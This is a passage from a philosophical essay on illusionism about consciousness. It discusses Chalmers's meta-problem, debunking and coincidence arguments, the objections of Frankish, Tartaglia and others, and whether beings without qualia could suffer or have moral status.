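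Illusionism's simplicity also depends on how hard the illusion is to explain. Jesse Prinz, who identifies felt qualities with physical or functional properties, suspects that explaining the illusion would be about as hard as explaining real qualia and would take much the same resources. Frankish answers that the more magical something seems, the easier it usually is to create the illusion of it than the real thing. But he admits that illusionists can so far offer only vague sketches of how the illusion of qualia arises.

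Parsimony is least effective against someone like Prinz, who adds nothing to the brain. He thinks felt redness is identical to a state we already believe in, much as water is H₂O. Frankish objects that we expect such an identity to make the higher-level property intelligible, and that Prinz's account leaves out the feature we wanted to understand. Frankish may be right, but his objection is that Prinz explains too little, so it doesn't rest on parsimony.

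### Explaining the belief in qualia

If qualia are evidence, it should matter where our belief in them comes from. Chalmers distinguishes the "easy" problems of consciousness, such as explaining how we learn or report what we see, from the "hard" problem of why any of this processing comes with a felt quality. He then describes a further problem, the *meta-problem*, which is to explain why we think there is a hard problem and say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical".

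Saying such things is behaviour, so the meta-problem is officially one of the easy problems. Chalmers wants to solve it in "topic-neutral" terms, which don't mention qualia or assume anything about whether they exist. In his preferred sketch, the brain has a simplified model of its own states that leaves out the mechanisms behind them. When you look at a tomato, your brain represents redness as a simple quality of the tomato, and represents you as directly aware of that quality. It would then seem to you that you were aware of something no mechanism could explain. Chalmers says this is closer to a careful statement of what needs explaining than to a full explanation.

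Schwarz's *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* argues that one method of processing sensory input would leave systems that use it puzzled about consciousness, even in a purely physical world. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris built a small program that produces a few reports similar in structure to ours. Chalmers notes that the program is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious.

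Suppose that somebody eventually finds a complete explanation of this kind. Chalmers sets out an argument that an illusionist could then use:

1. The correct explanation of our beliefs about qualia is independent of qualia.
2. If the explanation of those beliefs is independent of qualia, the beliefs aren't justified.
3. Therefore our beliefs about qualia aren't justified.

This is a debunking argument, like the one that undermines your conviction by pointing out that a zombie would share it. Philosophers have used similar arguments about God and morality. Richard Joyce, for example, argues that we have moral beliefs because of evolutionary pressures, and concludes that they aren't justified. On this view, a belief with such an origin could be correct only by luck, like the reading on a stopped clock. The argument allows that qualia could still exist, but unlike the appeal to parsimony, it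 challenges the realist's evidence as well as the realist's theory.

### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers expects the meta-problem to have a solution, so he doesn't reply that our beliefs about qualia are inexplicable. He gives three other answers.

He argues that a solution would explain only our dispositions to judge and report, but a belief about a quale contains more than those dispositions. In his view, as in Balog's, the quale is part of the belief, so nothing independent of qualia could fully explain the belief. He also argues that acquaintance justifies our beliefs about qualia, whatever caused them. A causal explanation would then undermine these beliefs only if it showed that we weren't acquainted with qualia.

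The other answer is that "independent" has several meanings. A neuroscientist could explain your belief that there is a table in front of you by describing only your brain, and the same brain activity could occur without a table. The explanation neither mentions nor requires a table, but it doesn't debunk your belief if a table in fact caused it. A physicist could also explain the belief by describing particles, without using the word "table", but this doesn't debunk it if those particles make up the table. An explanation debunks a belief only if it leaves the thing believed in with no causal role and no part in making up whatever has one.

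A solution to the meta-problem, which would explain our judgements about consciousness, might not show that qualia have no causal role. Chalmers is attracted to the view that qualia carry out the processes that produce these judgements, as water carries out the computations in Block's hydraulic computer. He calls this view *realizationism*. If it is right, an explanation of our judgements could leave out qualia, just as a description of the computer's program leaves out the water, even though qualia are among the causes.

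Frankish rejects the appeal to acquaintance because he thinks our sense of being acquainted with qualia is itself an artefact of how our sensory and introspective systems work. If he is right, we can't defend the belief in qualia by appealing to acquaintance, because the debunker explains away that sense of acquaintance too.

He also answers realizationism in his reply to Prinz. A brain state influences thought through those of its causal properties that match what it represents. Any other properties it has may have effects, but not ones that inform you of anything. The ink in a newspaper carries the news, but you wouldn't learn from the news what the ink was made of. So even if felt redness did carry information about the tomato, we would still need to know how it could give you information about itself. Dennett presses the same point when he asks "And then what happens?", meaning what a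 quale does next that leads you to judge that you have it.

This seems to me the most serious difficulty for realizationism.

Defenders of the quale have to show that the way redness feels causes you to believe in felt redness, not only that felt redness occurs somewhere in the chain of causes.

### The problem of coincidence

Chalmers thinks that any of his replies can block the debunking argument, but he is still uncomfortable. He therefore sets out a related argument about our intuitions, by which he means our dispositions to judge and say things about qualia:

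1. The explanation of our intuitions about qualia is independent of qualia.
2. If so, and the intuitions are correct, their correctness is a coincidence.
3. Their correctness is not a coincidence.
4. Therefore the intuitions are not correct.

A realist can't answer that qualia are part of the intuitions, or that acquaintance justifies the intuitions, because the argument concerns neither beliefs nor justification. Chalmers's table example still helps the realist, since if qualia cause our intuitions, it is less of a coincidence that the intuitions are correct. A realist who thinks that qualia cause nothing can appeal to laws of nature that connect qualia with brain processes. But then we seem lucky to have those laws. Under other laws, we might have had the same intuitions and no qualia, or have felt pleasure whenever we complained of pain.

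Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, directs this complaint at Chalmers. On the view he criticises, physical processes move Chalmers's fingers when he types his papers on consciousness, and qualia play no part. The papers are then right by "a separate and additional miracle".

Mørch's *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* offers a way to avoid the coincidence. On her view, felt qualities have causal powers by their nature, so pain, for example, might push us to escape it because of how it feels. In a strong version of the view, no system could have all the effects of pain without the quale. Our intuitions would then be right for a good reason, and the middleman argument would fail much earlier. But this version implies that a silicon circuit with the right connections either feels pain or can't play the role of pain, and we would need a strong reason to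 believe that.

Chalmers concludes that neither side has a satisfactory answer yet. He thinks realists have to show that qualia and the processes behind our judgements are inseparable in practice, and illusionists have to explain how a mind without qualia could be like *this*. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that work on the meta-problem will help with the hard problem. If White is right, even a complete explanation of why consciousness puzzles us might bring realists and illusionists no closer to agreement.

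### Are we more certain of pain than of any argument?

The philosopher G. E. Moore answered doubts about the external world by holding up his hands. He was surer that he had hands than he was of any premise in an argument to the contrary. Chalmers thinks that the best argument against illusionism has the same form:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. Therefore illusionism is false.

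Frankish would reject the second premise as it stands, because he agrees that people are in pain and denies only that pain has a felt quality. Chalmers answers that this felt quality is the very thing that strikes us as obvious. An illusionist who grants that pain feels like something has to explain why it does, and so faces the hard problem again. Chalmers thinks illusionists should openly deny the first premise, as he says Dennett did in a 1978 paper on whether a computer could feel pain.

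If an illusionist's premises together entail that there are no qualia, you can't consistently be more confident that all the premises are true than that there are no qualia. So if you are 99 per cent sure that you have qualia, you can be at most 1 per cent sure that all the premises are true. Likewise, if you are 80 per cent sure that all the premises are true, you can be at most 20 per cent sure that you have qualia. If your probabilities break this rule, you have to change at least one of them, but the rule doesn't determine which.

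Chalmers imagines how the conversation would continue. The illusionist says her theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. The realist agrees, but says his evidence is the pain, not the fact that he finds it obvious. The illusionist denies that this is evidence. Chalmers thinks the realist is right, though he admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side of the conversation and that the realist can seem to be stamping his foot.

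One reason for caution is that we can be just as sure of things we aren't acquainted with. Frankish reports Georges Rey's observation that we are as convinced that other people are conscious as we are that we ourselves are. Nobody is acquainted with another person's toothache, so something other than acquaintance must be able to produce such strong conviction. A realist can say that we extend to others what we know from our own case, but few parents reason this way when their child screams.

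But illusionists must explain this certainty too. Kammerer argues in *Can you believe it?* that two of the most promising illusionist theories fail to explain why we are so reluctant to accept that consciousness is an illusion. He tries to explain this reluctance with his own proposal about an innate theory of mind. Until some such proposal succeeds, an illusionist can say only that our certainty might have an explanation that doesn't involve qualia, which is less than the debunking argument requires.

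### Does illusionism undermine itself?

Tartaglia objects in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, although he agrees that qualia are illusory. He rejects physicalism and thinks illusionism is untenable for physicalists. When you close your eyes and seem to see a vivid patch of red, a physicalist illusionist says that you are merely inclined to judge that one is there. Tartaglia argues that since nothing in the brain or anywhere else resembles the patch, this judgement has a cause, but you have no evidence for it and so no rational basis for making it.

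Tartaglia then argues that if our judgements about experience are completely unreliable, we should also doubt physics, and with it the case for illusionism. People worked out the scientific picture of the world from their experiences, and that picture is the illusionist's main reason for rejecting qualia. In the same way, if a book central to a thousand years of Egyptology proved completely unreliable, we would have to doubt much of what we believed about ancient Egypt.

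Frankish replies that illusionists don't think our judgements about experience are completely unreliable. You can be right that you are seeing a red postbox, where red is a way of reflecting light, and wrong only in thinking that your experience has a reddish feel. We evolved senses that track such properties, and scientists have learned more about these properties by checking and correcting our perceptions.

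The drone that looks for red crosses supports his answer. It finds them by processing numbers, and it would find them just as well if it also printed the false sentence "I checked the screen". That sentence is only wrong about how the drone works, so its list of crosses would still be good evidence of where the field hospitals were. Scientists similarly need accurate readings from their instruments, and they can record a reading without knowing what it feels like.

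Tartaglia anticipates part of this reply. He says the shape you find in your experience of an apple is illusory too, so you can't use it to learn the apple's shape. He also claims that experiences enter into our reasoning only because of how they feel, which illusionists deny. If your visual system carries information about the apple's shape, you can reason from that information whether or not anything in you has a felt shape. You can also check the result by picking up the apple or measuring it.

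Even a radical misrepresentation can be useful. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid object that couldn't exist, but Frankish describes a real object, a "Gregundrum", that looks like one from the right angle. The best way to pick out Gregundra would be to look for things that seem to be impossible triangles. Your visual system would misrepresent every one of them, but you would still identify them correctly. Frankish suggests that our concepts of felt qualities may also pick out real physical properties while misdescribing them.

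So the objection doesn't show that illusionism destroys the evidence for physics. Tartaglia's point about introspection is harder to dismiss, because for illusionists nothing makes it true that the red patch has a felt quality. But illusions can give us reasons for false judgements. Someone who has never measured the two lines with arrowheads has a good reason to think they are unequal, until they learn how the lines were drawn. If illusionists are right, most people's belief in qualia could be reasonable in the same way.

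Tartaglia proposes instead that our experiences belong to a reality outside space and time, much as a dreamer's sleeping head is outside the dream. He says we can say nothing substantive about this reality. Frankish doesn't see how it could then help us understand consciousness, and he makes the same complaint about Russellian monism.

### Would a being without the quale suffer?

Suppose you and your duplicate both have toothache. The duplicate groans, can't concentrate, begs for a dentist, and dreads the next attack as much as you do. If a quale is the functional role, the duplicate can't lack it and suffers as you do. But if the quale is something else and the duplicate lacks it, a realist may say that nothing bad is happening to the duplicate, because nothing feels bad to it. On that view, this undetectable difference would matter more than any difference a test could find.

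Illusionists face a problem here, because these three claims can't all be true:

- A being has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake, only if it is conscious.
- Consciousness is entirely an illusion.
- Some beings have moral status.

A realist rejects the second claim. Hardly anyone wants to reject the third, so an illusionist has to reject the first or distinguish two senses of "consciousness". Frankish can say that consciousness as Schwitzgebel defines it is real, and that moral status requires it but doesn't require felt qualities. This makes the three claims consistent, but it doesn't explain why consciousness in that sense should matter.

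Kammerer (2019), in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness*, notes that many situations seem good or bad because of how they feel to someone. If illusionists accept that value depends on felt qualities, they may have to revise their moral views, perhaps even concluding that no toothache has ever been bad in the way we thought. If they deny it, they have to explain what else makes a toothache bad. Carlsmith (2021), in *Grokking illusionism*, also expects accepting illusionism to force large changes in ethics.

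Frankish answers that the reactions are what matter. A toothache is bad because it distresses you, takes over your thoughts, and makes you desperate for it to stop. On his view, these reactions are real, and your duplicate has them too. Pain asymbolia, in which people recognise their pains without finding them distressing, provides some support. But a realist can reply that distress also has a felt quality, which the duplicate lacks.

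To imagine illusionism, Carlsmith suggests thinking of the red stripe as part of a story the brain tells, in which the stripe has a special quality that nothing really has. We can think of the felt awfulness of toothache in the same way. Your brain's representation of your own toothache keeps you awake at night, which a fictional character's toothache doesn't do. An illusionist who agrees with Frankish can say that this is why your toothache matters, even if its awfulness, like agony in a novel, is only part of a story.

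It is less clear which reactions a being must have. If a state matters only when introspection misrepresents it as having a felt quality, then the distress of a crying newborn that couldn't introspect wouldn't matter, which seems wrong. If wanting the state to stop is enough, the newborn's distress does matter, but we would have to decide whether a very simple machine with a goal wants anything in the relevant sense. Our desires may also seem important to us partly because they feel like something, so an argument that undermines our belief in the feeling might also undermine our reason for caring about the desire.

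Realists have a different problem, which is that they can't tell which beings have the quale they think matters. If there are plenty of painkillers, this may make no practical difference. A realist who thinks the duplicate might be suffering will give it a dose to be safe, and an illusionist who thinks reactions matter will give it one because it is suffering. But if only one dose is left, a realist who is convinced that the duplicate has no qualia should give it to you, while the illusionist has no reason to prefer you and could decide by tossing a coin.
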